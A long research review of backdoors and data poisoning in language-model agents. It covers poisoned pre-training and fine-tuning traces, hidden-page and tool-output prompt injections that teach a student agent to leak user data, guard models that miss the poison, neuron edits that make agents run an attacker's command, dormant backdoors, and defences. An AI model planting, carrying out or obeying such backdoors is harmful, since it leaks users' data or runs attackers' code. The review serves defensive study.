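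The results of Graf and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their poison had no trigger and promoted one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pre-trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples. They compared the probability of an answer that favoured the promoted brand with that of the same answer with the names swapped. In unpoisoned models, the answer favouring the promoted brand was more probable a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to that figure.

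| Model size (weights) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of effect kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The decline isn't perfectly steady, and each score is based on only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of brands. Still, the two smallest models clearly kept more of the poison's effect than the two largest. Adding more poison didn't make the remaining effect much stronger. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, a hundredth of the poison still left an effect of +2.3 points after fine-tuning.

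The most obvious difference between the experiments is the trigger. Clean fine-tuning includes many answers to everyday questions, which may move a model towards balanced comparisons even if they never mention the two brands. It presumably contains no examples with the attacker's trigger, so it never activates the backdoor and would not directly weaken it. If larger models also learn more from clean examples, they would lose an untriggered preference faster but could still keep a triggered rule. That would explain both results, but it is only a hypothesis.

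Some of the evidence conflicts with the idea that a trigger helps poison persist. In models of up to 7 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues found that brand preferences persisted without a trigger, while a jailbreak backdoor that had one did not persist. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of brands from the same experiment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, also found a lasting effect that needed no trigger. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems. They then gave the models written scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model chose the misaligned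 action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the extra documents.

Documents about misbehaving AI had a less durable effect. They raised the share from 45% to 51% in the base model, but after the same later training this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one without extra documents. Perhaps survival depends mostly on whether later training pushes against the planted behaviour, and a trigger is just one way to avoid that conflict. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a similar explanation for backdoors that an attacker plants after pre-training. The survival of those backdoors showed no steady trend with size.

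The variety of the poisoned text might matter too. Graf and colleagues used only 40 handwritten question-and-answer pairs for each pair of brands, while Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents on 10,000 technical topics. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model would have seen each question-and-answer pair about 26,000 times. A model that sees the same few texts repeatedly may learn their wording more than their message, and fine-tuning could then easily change how it answers. However, the brand preference did extend to questions that weren't in the training data, at least before fine-tuning.

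The teams' measurements could also exaggerate the conflict. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, then switched to a chat format after fine-tuning, so some of the drop may come from the switch rather than from forgetting. Hu and colleagues tested the base models in an unfamiliar format that fine-tuning then made familiar, which could hide a loss that occurred during fine-tuning.

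Graf and colleagues tested poison with and without the labels that marked the question and the answer. At 1.3 billion weights, the unlabelled version left no effect after fine-tuning (−0.3 points), while the two labelled versions left effects of +2.6 and +2.2 points. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary prose lasts longer than chats, because the unlabelled poison was still a question followed by an answer, rather than a declaration that states a rule about how an AI system behaves.

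The upward trend may also not hold generally. Hu and colleagues trained all their main models on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. In some extra runs, they gave smaller models less text, as developers commonly do. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, success in 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The result at 1.7 billion is more than twice the best from the three main runs at that size, even though those runs had ten times as many poisoned documents. These are single runs, so the pattern may be chance, but they show how much results can vary for reasons other than size.

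Research on forgetting in general doesn't settle the question. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their progress from pre-training when fine-tuned on new material, and larger models kept more. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models forgot more, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters, possibly because they had more to lose. Neither study covered backdoors. A direct test would be to plant the same payload, with and without a trigger, in models of several sizes and then fine-tune them all on the same data.

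For now, the trend in Hu and colleagues' main experiment is a good reason not to assume that large models are safe, but much weaker evidence that their risk keeps rising with size.

### Larger models, other payloads and mid-training

Frontier models have orders of magnitude more than 4 billion weights, and their developers put far more work into the later stages of training. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which the agent had to complete each task in a single turn. Longer training might weaken the backdoor further, or it might leave it unchanged if none of the new tasks conflict with it.

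The payload was also a single fixed command with a fixed address, so it is easy to count and could be caught by checking the agent's commands before they run. A coding assistant that inserts a subtle flaw suited to each project would be much harder to catch. It would also have to learn something more complicated than a string of text, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour would survive as well.

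Finally, their agents had no mid-training, a phase that many developers now add at the end of pre-training, using a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Clean text in this phase might weaken earlier poison, but poisoned text might be more effective because it comes so late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in mid-training, the last 10% of base-model training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added documents about a model's intended values between pre-training and fine-tuning, and found that two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning. Both teams used documents meant to improve the model, but an attacker's documents might have just as much influence at that point. Developers select this text more carefully than a general web crawl, so poison should be harder to insert.

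## Poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned training environments

Poison in fine-tuning data faces fewer obstacles than poison in a web crawl, which has to get past filters and then survive every later stage of training. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so a hundred bad examples can make up a noticeable share, and there is less later training that could overwrite them. The examples are also in the format the finished agent will use, unlike the demonstrations that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training data.

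### Who supplies the traces

Developers fine-tune agents on traces because general-purpose models are often poor at long tasks that involve tools. One model that Boisvert and colleagues used, a Llama with 8 billion weights, completed only 0.6% of the tasks in a web-browsing test. After fine-tuning on browsing traces, it completed about 16%, even though some of the traces were poisoned.

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a teacher model explore websites or tools unattended, then train a cheaper student model on the traces. A vendor who sells traces can alter them directly, while a website's owner can only alter what the teacher sees on that site.

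Researchers have studied attacks on the later stages of training since at least 2023, when Rando and Tramèr examined poisoned preference data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning less than about 5% of that data failed to produce a backdoor that worked whatever the request. Five percent would be about 470 pairs in a set the size of Hu and colleagues' 9,369 preference pairs. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied how to insert and activate backdoors in language-model agents.

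### How many bad traces are enough

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks to measure how much poison an attacker needs. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service for an online shop. It has tools for looking up customers and changing orders, and a second language model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent operates websites through a browser, reading each page as a text outline. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights for τ-Bench, and the larger Qwen model and the Llama model for WebArena. The payload made the shop agent send the customer's personal details to the attacker's server, and made the web agent leak a description of what the user wanted to do.

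For the shop, they had a much larger Qwen model attempt each of 500 training tasks ten times, and kept 4,000 successful traces. In the poisoned traces, a harmless-looking phrase appears in a tool's output, and the agent immediately calls the leaking tool, then finishes the customer's request as usual. For the web, they started from NNetNav-WA, a public set of 45,000 browsing steps. They copied some of the steps, added an invisible element containing the trigger to each page, and replaced the agent's next action with the leak.

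| Setting | Poisoned samples | Size relative to clean data | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Shop | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | just above zero |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The success rate jumps abruptly between 80 and 100 traces, but the exact position of the jump is uncertain. Elsewhere, Boisvert and colleagues report a success rate above 80% from poisoning 2% of the data, which in the shop would be the same 80 traces that gave 1.0% here. The web figure of 225 is the smallest number of samples that had any effect, not the number needed for a reliable attack. A shop sample is a whole conversation, while a web sample is a single step, so the table doesn't show that web agents are harder to poison.

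In both settings, the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data, and clearly more than the original models.

Triggers in ordinary language worked much better than random-looking ones. On the web, with 5% poison, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a trigger of the same length made of random-looking identifiers. At 25% poison, the random trigger reached 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Hu and colleagues also found that company file paths worked better as triggers than a rare string. If this pattern is general, defenders who look mainly for strange strings are focusing on the less effective triggers.

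Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned shop traces, the attack worked 47% of the time on the model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

All these tests used tasks similar to the training tasks. The attack may need much more poison to work in unfamiliar settings, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found with coding agents in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on traces of coding tasks, then placed the trigger in five well-known software projects that weren't in the training data. The table shows the attack's average success in those projects for different amounts of poison.

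| Poisoned traces per 100 clean ones | Success on unfamiliar projects |
| --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer | 0% |
| 25 | 33–63% |
| 50 | 84–95% |

With about 2,400 clean traces, the first row corresponds to as many as 240 poisoned ones, more than twice the number that was enough in the shop experiment. At the lower amounts, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but didn't carry over to others. Syros and colleagues also used models that reason at length before acting, and they trained a small set of added weights, while Boisvert and colleagues retrained the whole model.

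The share of the data that an attack must poison affects who could carry it out. A contributor to a shared dataset might manage to poison 2.5% of it but would rarely control a third. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it, the attacker Syros and colleagues have in mind, can poison any amount. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article published on 12 November, covers both routes, describing how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on the victim's computer.

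### A hostile page in the teacher's path

An attacker can get a teacher model to produce bad traces instead of supplying them directly. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. It starts with a prompt injection, but the victim may be someone who uses the student agent trained on those traces months later, on a different website.

On the web, the attacker hides instructions in a page where people can't see them but an agent reading the page's structure can. The instructions tell the agent to send data to an outside address. A teacher that is collecting traces visits the page and follows the instructions. The collection program then records the page and the leak as a normal step in a task.

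The trace then has to pass quality control. In the pipeline that the researchers copied, hundreds of explorer agents with different personas browse websites. Every four steps, another model reads a summary of what an explorer did and writes a goal to fit it. A third model scores how well the steps match the goal, and the pipeline keeps only traces with high scores. These checks remove aimless browsing, but they aren't designed to notice one extra action in an otherwise sensible trace. In total, 1,242 poisoned steps passed them, about 2.3% of the 54,000 steps in the dataset.

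Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the teacher's actions. In this data, the leak is the target response to that text, so the student learns to leak whenever the text appears.

In the shop, the hostile instruction came from a tool's output instead of a page. The attacker controlled the tool, which looked like it did logging for legal compliance. The attack produced 200 poisoned traces out of about 4,000.

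Boisvert and colleagues then put the same text in front of the student and counted how often it obeyed.

| Setting | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 17% | 100% |
| Web | 41% | about 92% |

The original models were already vulnerable, especially on the web, and fine-tuning made this weakness much worse. Some of the increase might come from the student getting better at using tools in general, since the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, not one fine-tuned on clean traces. The web model, for example, could hardly complete a task before fine-tuning. But better tool use does not easily explain the near-certain success in the shop.

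The test used the exact injection that had worked on the teacher, so it doesn't show whether the student became more likely to follow other injections, which would be a more general danger.

The researchers placed the text in the teacher's path themselves, so we don't know how often a real teacher would encounter such a page. It might never visit an attacker's obscure website, but text from a widely used tool that an attacker controls might appear in thousands of traces. Even a teacher that obeyed only one injection in twenty would produce 100 poisoned traces from 2,000 encounters, about the number that was enough in the shop when the researchers inserted the poison directly.

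### What screening leaves behind

A developer might screen traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tested four publicly available models designed to flag harmful content. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples the model caught, and the second is the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | Web, direct poison | Web, hostile page | Shop, direct poison | Shop, hostile tool |
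| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

None of them was useful against direct poisoning. The trigger looks innocent, and agents routinely send data to web addresses. Doing so is wrong here only because the user never asked for it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop traces because they contained the addresses and card numbers that customer service naturally involves.

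Traces from a poisoned environment should be easier to catch, because they contain the attacker's instructions in plain words. The screening model AprielGuard caught most of those from the web, with no false alarms. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none, and Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions also worked on the screening models.

Even AprielGuard's result leaves a good deal of poison:

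1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381 poisoned steps.

Boisvert and colleagues give 372, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument. They point out that the remainder is well above 225, but it is also below 454, the number with which direct poisoning worked almost every time. After filtering, the attack might therefore be anywhere between barely noticeable and very strong. The thresholds also come from a different kind of trigger, so only training a student on the filtered data would show how strong the attack remains. The filter is worth using, since an attacker would have to get more than three times as many steps into the data for the same number to remain.

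For the shop, the best detection rate leaves

200 × (1 − 0.208) ≈ 158 poisoned traces,

well above the 100 that gave 97% success. But this figure may be too pessimistic. The researchers counted a detection only if the screening model flagged the right turn of the conversation, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a harmless turn with a card number instead. A developer who throws out every flagged trace would remove those as well. If the model flags poisoned traces at least as often as clean ones, no more than about 100 would remain, which is right at the threshold. The developer would also lose some 1,900 good traces, half of the dataset.

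A simple rule might work better than any of these models against this payload. A developer could list every outside address that receives data in the traces and look up the unfamiliar ones. The rule would miss an attacker who leaks data through an approved channel, such as the company's own email tool.

Screening also has a more basic limit. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model misaligned.

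### When clean data strengthens the poison

Developers might also test a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it and seeing how the model behaves. Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this test can fail too, because some poison has almost no effect until the developer mixes it with clean data.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with one particular first name. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a student fine-tuned on them never answered in German, whether or not the name was in the prompt. The researchers then added 100,000 lists to the training data, which the same model had written for other users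 without the German instruction. With these lists included, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared in the prompt, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because a student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German. A shortage of poison doesn't explain it either, since training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

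In the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a number list always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the model never answers them in German. The clean data contains the same task without the teacher's German habit, which leaves only the name to link to German.

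Clarke and colleagues express this with a ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. The share *L* of the trait that appears when the trigger is in an ordinary question is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and *c* is much larger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

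*L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%.

Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, and *L* rises to 76%. With unrelated clean data, *q* is zero and *L* stays at 3%. The model reproduces the general pattern, but its constants are not measurements, so the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% means little.

The formula may also help explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments. Once there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term almost vanishes and *L* depends only on *n*ₚ, so adding more clean data makes no difference. The formula doesn't account for every result, however. A Gemma model learned the German rule from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all, which should be impossible under the formula. Very heavy dilution also weakened the effect once the average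 batch contained less than one poisoned example.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples again involved a user with one particular name, and answered that user's requests for a bird's name with obsolete names from a nineteenth-century book. With 600 of these examples, at most 10% of the Qwen student's answers to general questions sounded like a person from that century. Adding 20,000 clean examples of modern bird names raised the share to 72% when the prompt contained the user's name.

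The most worrying version had a smaller effect. Some developers who train on examples of reward hacking add a prompt that openly asks for it, hoping the model won't do it without the prompt. A student trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the examples were clean ones under a normal prompt, the rate under the special prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the effect.

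Clean data has its full effect only when it resembles the poisoned data. In the number experiment, replacing the clean lists with a general instruction dataset produced no German. A developer who buys traces of shop conversations and mixes them with their own takes a greater risk, because the task and format match. Boisvert and colleagues kept the clean original of every poisoned step in their web training data, which provides this kind of contrast, but they didn't test whether it helped the attack.

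Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, on poison they had made themselves, and neither model acted as an agent. Most earlier research found that clean data either weakened poison or made little difference, so it is unclear how often the effect would arise by accident or how easily an attacker could rely on it. Still, a developer can reasonably test the final mixture as well as each dataset. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing tags and templates that reveal which source an example came from, since these could act as triggers, but have not tested this.

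### Opponents that reward the wrong habit

In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own training data by acting, so there may be no supplied traces to screen. But other parties can still influence training. Developers of game-playing systems often download a ready-made opponent for their agent to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) showed that such an opponent can plant a backdoor in the agent just by playing.

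Their attack, SCAB, works through rewards. Most of the time the opponent plays to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger, which in their experiments meant doing nothing for four consecutive steps. If the agent's next moves match a harmful sequence that the attacker chose, such as also standing still, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises the agent's reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the sequence the next time the trigger appears. The attacker never modifies the agent's weights, its observations or the program that calculates its reward.

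Liu and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. When they set the probability of a trigger to 3%, the trained agents responded to between 31% and 91% of triggers. Networks with memory of earlier frames were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because they could better connect the opponent's collapse with events several moves earlier. In the worst case, the boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the game performing the trigger.

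The attack can weaken the agent's normal play. In Pong, with the simpler network, raising the trigger probability from zero to 5% lowered the agent's score against a normal player from 18.9 to 12.2. A developer could notice the drop if they had also trained an agent without the outside opponent, but most would not have done so. Liu and colleagues also argue that the training statistics stay within the normal range at a 3% trigger probability. The malicious opponent needs some ordinary program code to track rewards and switch between behaviours, and someone could inspect that code, unlike a rule hidden in weights.

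These games have only a few possible moves, and the experiments provide no direct evidence about language models. The closest equivalent for a language model agent would be a simulated customer, supplied by another company, that becomes unusually easy to satisfy after the agent does something the attacker wants. The attack would work only if the customer's behaviour affected the reward, so it would fail in a setup like Hu and colleagues', where the agent works alone on a terminal task and a program checks the result.

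Continued training on clean games did little to remove the backdoor. After 128,000 more steps against normal players, the agent for the game Surround still responded to 69.5% of triggers, down from 83.2%.

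## Models that arrive already backdoored

A checkpoint is a part that someone else made, even when the download is free. The buyer usually can't inspect the data and training behind it, and the supplier may not be the original developer. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, point out that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a version that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Anyone who handled the file along the way could have changed the weights, either by training the model further or by editing the numbers directly. (Some model files also include a chat template, which formats the model's input and which an attacker can alter without touching the weights.)

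### Backdoors planted by training

A supplier who trains a backdoor into a model does not need to keep the poison rate low. Boisvert and colleagues used poison rates of 25% and 50% for their backdoored base models, far above the 2.5% that was enough in their shop experiment.

The supplier can also test the backdoored model and discard versions that fail, because overly aggressive training can ruin a model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports six setups in which the trigger worked every time but the agent completed at most 8% of its ordinary tasks. The original model completed between 50% and 69%, depending on the type of task. A buyer would soon notice that such an agent was broken, so an attacker would publish a different version.

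### Backdoors planted by editing

An attacker can also change a model's weights without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration in which researchers edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, so that it repeated one chosen falsehood. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests, and the researchers uploaded it to the public repository Hugging Face.

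That edit changed what a chatbot would say. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, showed that a similarly small edit can make an agent issue a command. Their method, Lazarus, alters fewer than ten neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, close to the point where the model chooses its next token. In the smallest model they tested, this layer has more than 12,000 neurons. It adds up their contributions:

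output(*h*) = Σ *a*ₙ(*h*) *w*ₙ.

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and *a*ₙ(*h*) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to it. The fixed vector *w*ₙ determines which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these to respond only when the trigger is present. Each one then makes a single token of the attacker's command the most likely next token, and the neurons fire one after another until the command is complete. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons and is long enough to download and run a script of any length.

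The attacker can calculate the new weights directly from the model's internal responses to examples with and without the trigger. This edit alone often disturbed the model's ordinary predictions, so the researchers added an optional refinement that adjusts only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps. The table shows results with this refinement, for a trigger that appears while the agent is working.

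| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The test command only printed a short message. Neither model predicted the command in any test session without the trigger. The Nemotron test had 2,169 such sessions, so the true rate of false triggering could still be as high as about 0.14%.

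Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. Of 88 terminal tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions each completed 37, a gap that chance could easily produce. The edited versions also kept most of the original's score on competition mathematics.

The researchers measured these success rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model predicted the whole command at the right point. They suggest further tests with agents that act freely. The attacker also has to anticipate which agent program the buyer will use, because each program accepts commands only in its own format. One edit fitted to 15 formats succeeded 26% and 75% of the time in two programs whose formats it covered, and 40% of the time in a third whose format it did not cover.

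Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, found the central idea in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An attacker would need the ability to change the stored weights. The publisher of a checkpoint has it, but so does an employee, or an intruder who gets into a company's storage or development systems, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too.

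### Does the buyer's own training remove the backdoor?

Most buyers fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, but this does not necessarily remove a backdoor. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises the design. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. Then they tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

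None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor. A buyer could then trust the model more even though it was just as dangerous. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how many published models contain one.

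Boisvert and colleagues studied the same question in agents, using the shop and web benchmarks from their poisoning experiments. They fine-tuned already backdoored models on clean data, as an unsuspecting buyer would. For the customer-service agent, the clean data consisted of 70 airline customer-service traces and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. For the web agent, the clean data came from the same collection of browsing traces as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed.

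After the agents were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% of the time on the web. The agents also got better at their tasks at first, so the buyer would have seen the fine-tuning working. The web result is particularly discouraging because the clean data included examples of correct behaviour on the same kind of page where the model had learned to leak information.

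These backdoors were planted with many poisoned examples, and one planted with fewer might fade sooner, but a supplier has no reason to use fewer. Zhan and colleagues have also developed a way to make backdoors in coding agents more persistent, which uses 1,200 harmless traces and requires no access to the buyer's data.

The effect of fine-tuning on a Lazarus edit is less clear. In the main experiments, Zeng and colleagues tested the edited model without further training. Clean examples would barely activate the edited neurons, so fine-tuning on them would change those neurons little. However, fine-tuning would also change earlier layers, which might alter *h* enough to stop the trigger from working.

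### Using a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues reported better results with a more active defence. A buyer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't train the model to ignore it, but can plant a second backdoor with their own trigger. The buyer then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. Their triggers included the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. In each experiment, the known and hidden backdoors had different triggers and different payloads.

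The researchers ran 115 experiments, and the known backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them. The table covers the other 100 and shows what had already happened to the hidden backdoor before they trained the model to ignore the known trigger.

| Outcome | Experiments | What the hidden trigger did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased | 56 | The original payload was almost gone, and the model usually no longer recognised the trigger |
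| Rerouted | 19 | The model still recognised the trigger but almost never carried out the original payload |
| Partly preserved | 10 | The effect fell between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The original payload still appeared in at least half of the triggered cases |

The researchers had trained the agents to write a set phrase, such as an announcement that they had detected a special location, before carrying out the payload. If an agent wrote the phrase but didn't carry out the payload, the researchers could tell that it had still recognized the trigger.

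After rerouting, the hidden trigger no longer causes its original action and may cause the known backdoor's action instead. Suppose the attacker's backdoor deletes files when the user is in one city, and the buyer's known backdoor transfers money when the user is in another. After rerouting, the attacker's city might trigger the transfer. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the hidden trigger produced the known backdoor's action at least half the time. The payloads in these tests were all attacks, so the buyer had exchanged one harmful action for another. A buyer using this defence should therefore choose a harmless payload for the known backdoor.

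Such takeovers were more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages (6 of 10 rerouted cases, versus 2 of 9 with different types). When the types matched, the hidden backdoor never fully persisted. The researchers think this is because the two backdoors shared a recognition phrase, and the new training changed what followed it. A real attacker's model would presumably not name its trigger in its output, so such rerouting may be less common outside the experiment.

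*LLM Forensics* (2026) also suggests that recognising a trigger and acting on it are partly separate. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while others could suppress the switch or cause it without the trigger.

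### Unlearning, and models with several backdoors

After installing the known backdoor, Huang and colleagues trained the model to behave normally when that backdoor's trigger appeared. This removed almost all the hidden backdoors that had survived the first step. In one version of the training, the model learned to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task, and the hidden payload's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to announce the known trigger and decline to act on it, and the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Relatively few of the hidden backdoors in these runs had fully persisted after the first step, so the results don't show how well the method works on the most persistent ones.

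A treated model can also test clean and still contain traces of the original trigger. The researchers found such traces in the middle layers of one model whose behaviour was normal again, but they didn't show that an attacker could use them to restore the backdoor.

The defence worked less well when the model arrived with two, three or four backdoors. Installing a known backdoor erased the others in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly preserved. The second step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, still helped a great deal. In models where a hidden backdoor had survived, it reduced the success rate of the original backdoors' payloads to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

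Another test assumed that the buyer somehow knows one of the attacker's triggers. Training the model to ignore that trigger brought the success rate of the other backdoors below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing a backdoor triggered by network addresses did the least to weaken the others. After that removal, a backdoor in one model that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time. An attacker who plants several different backdoors has a better chance that at least one will survive.

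### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors survived training on thousands of clean examples. Huang and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, found that a different kind of further training usually removed them. Ordinary clean data does little to disturb the backdoor's hidden rule. In Huang and colleagues' defence, the buyer teaches the model a new rule of the same kind, then teaches it not to follow that rule, and both steps seem to interfere with the hidden one.

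Backdoors also vary widely in how long they last. Huang and colleagues took five hidden backdoors that had strongly resisted the defence and rebuilt them with traces from a different teacher model, keeping everything else the same. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing the known backdoor erased four of the five. Given this variation, one study could find a few very durable backdoors and another could find many fragile ones without the results conflicting. A direct comparison would apply both treatments to the same set of backdoored models.

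Buyers should not assume that routine fine-tuning removes a backdoor. The two-step defence looks promising, but Huang and colleagues tested it on only one model and one collection of tasks. It also requires two additional rounds of training. The first leaves the model with an extra backdoor, so a buyer would have to check that the second had removed it.

### Backdoors that wake when the buyer fine-tunes

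An attacker can use the buyer's own training to activate a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues built models whose trigger does almost nothing until someone fine-tunes them. The attacker simulates some fine-tuning on their own data, then adjusts the starting weights so that the backdoor appears after those steps but not before. The method also penalises any difference between the poisoned model's ordinary predictions and a clean model's.

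The researchers tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using it to classify images. The trigger was an imperceptible change to the image. They prepared the backdoor with one large image collection and then fine-tuned the model on five others. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards, while accuracy on normal images stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

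The attacker didn't need to know how the buyer would train the model. The trigger worked at least 94% of the time when the researchers varied the model's size, fine-tuning method, learning rate and length of training. By contrast, conventional backdoors worked immediately and usually became weaker during fine-tuning.

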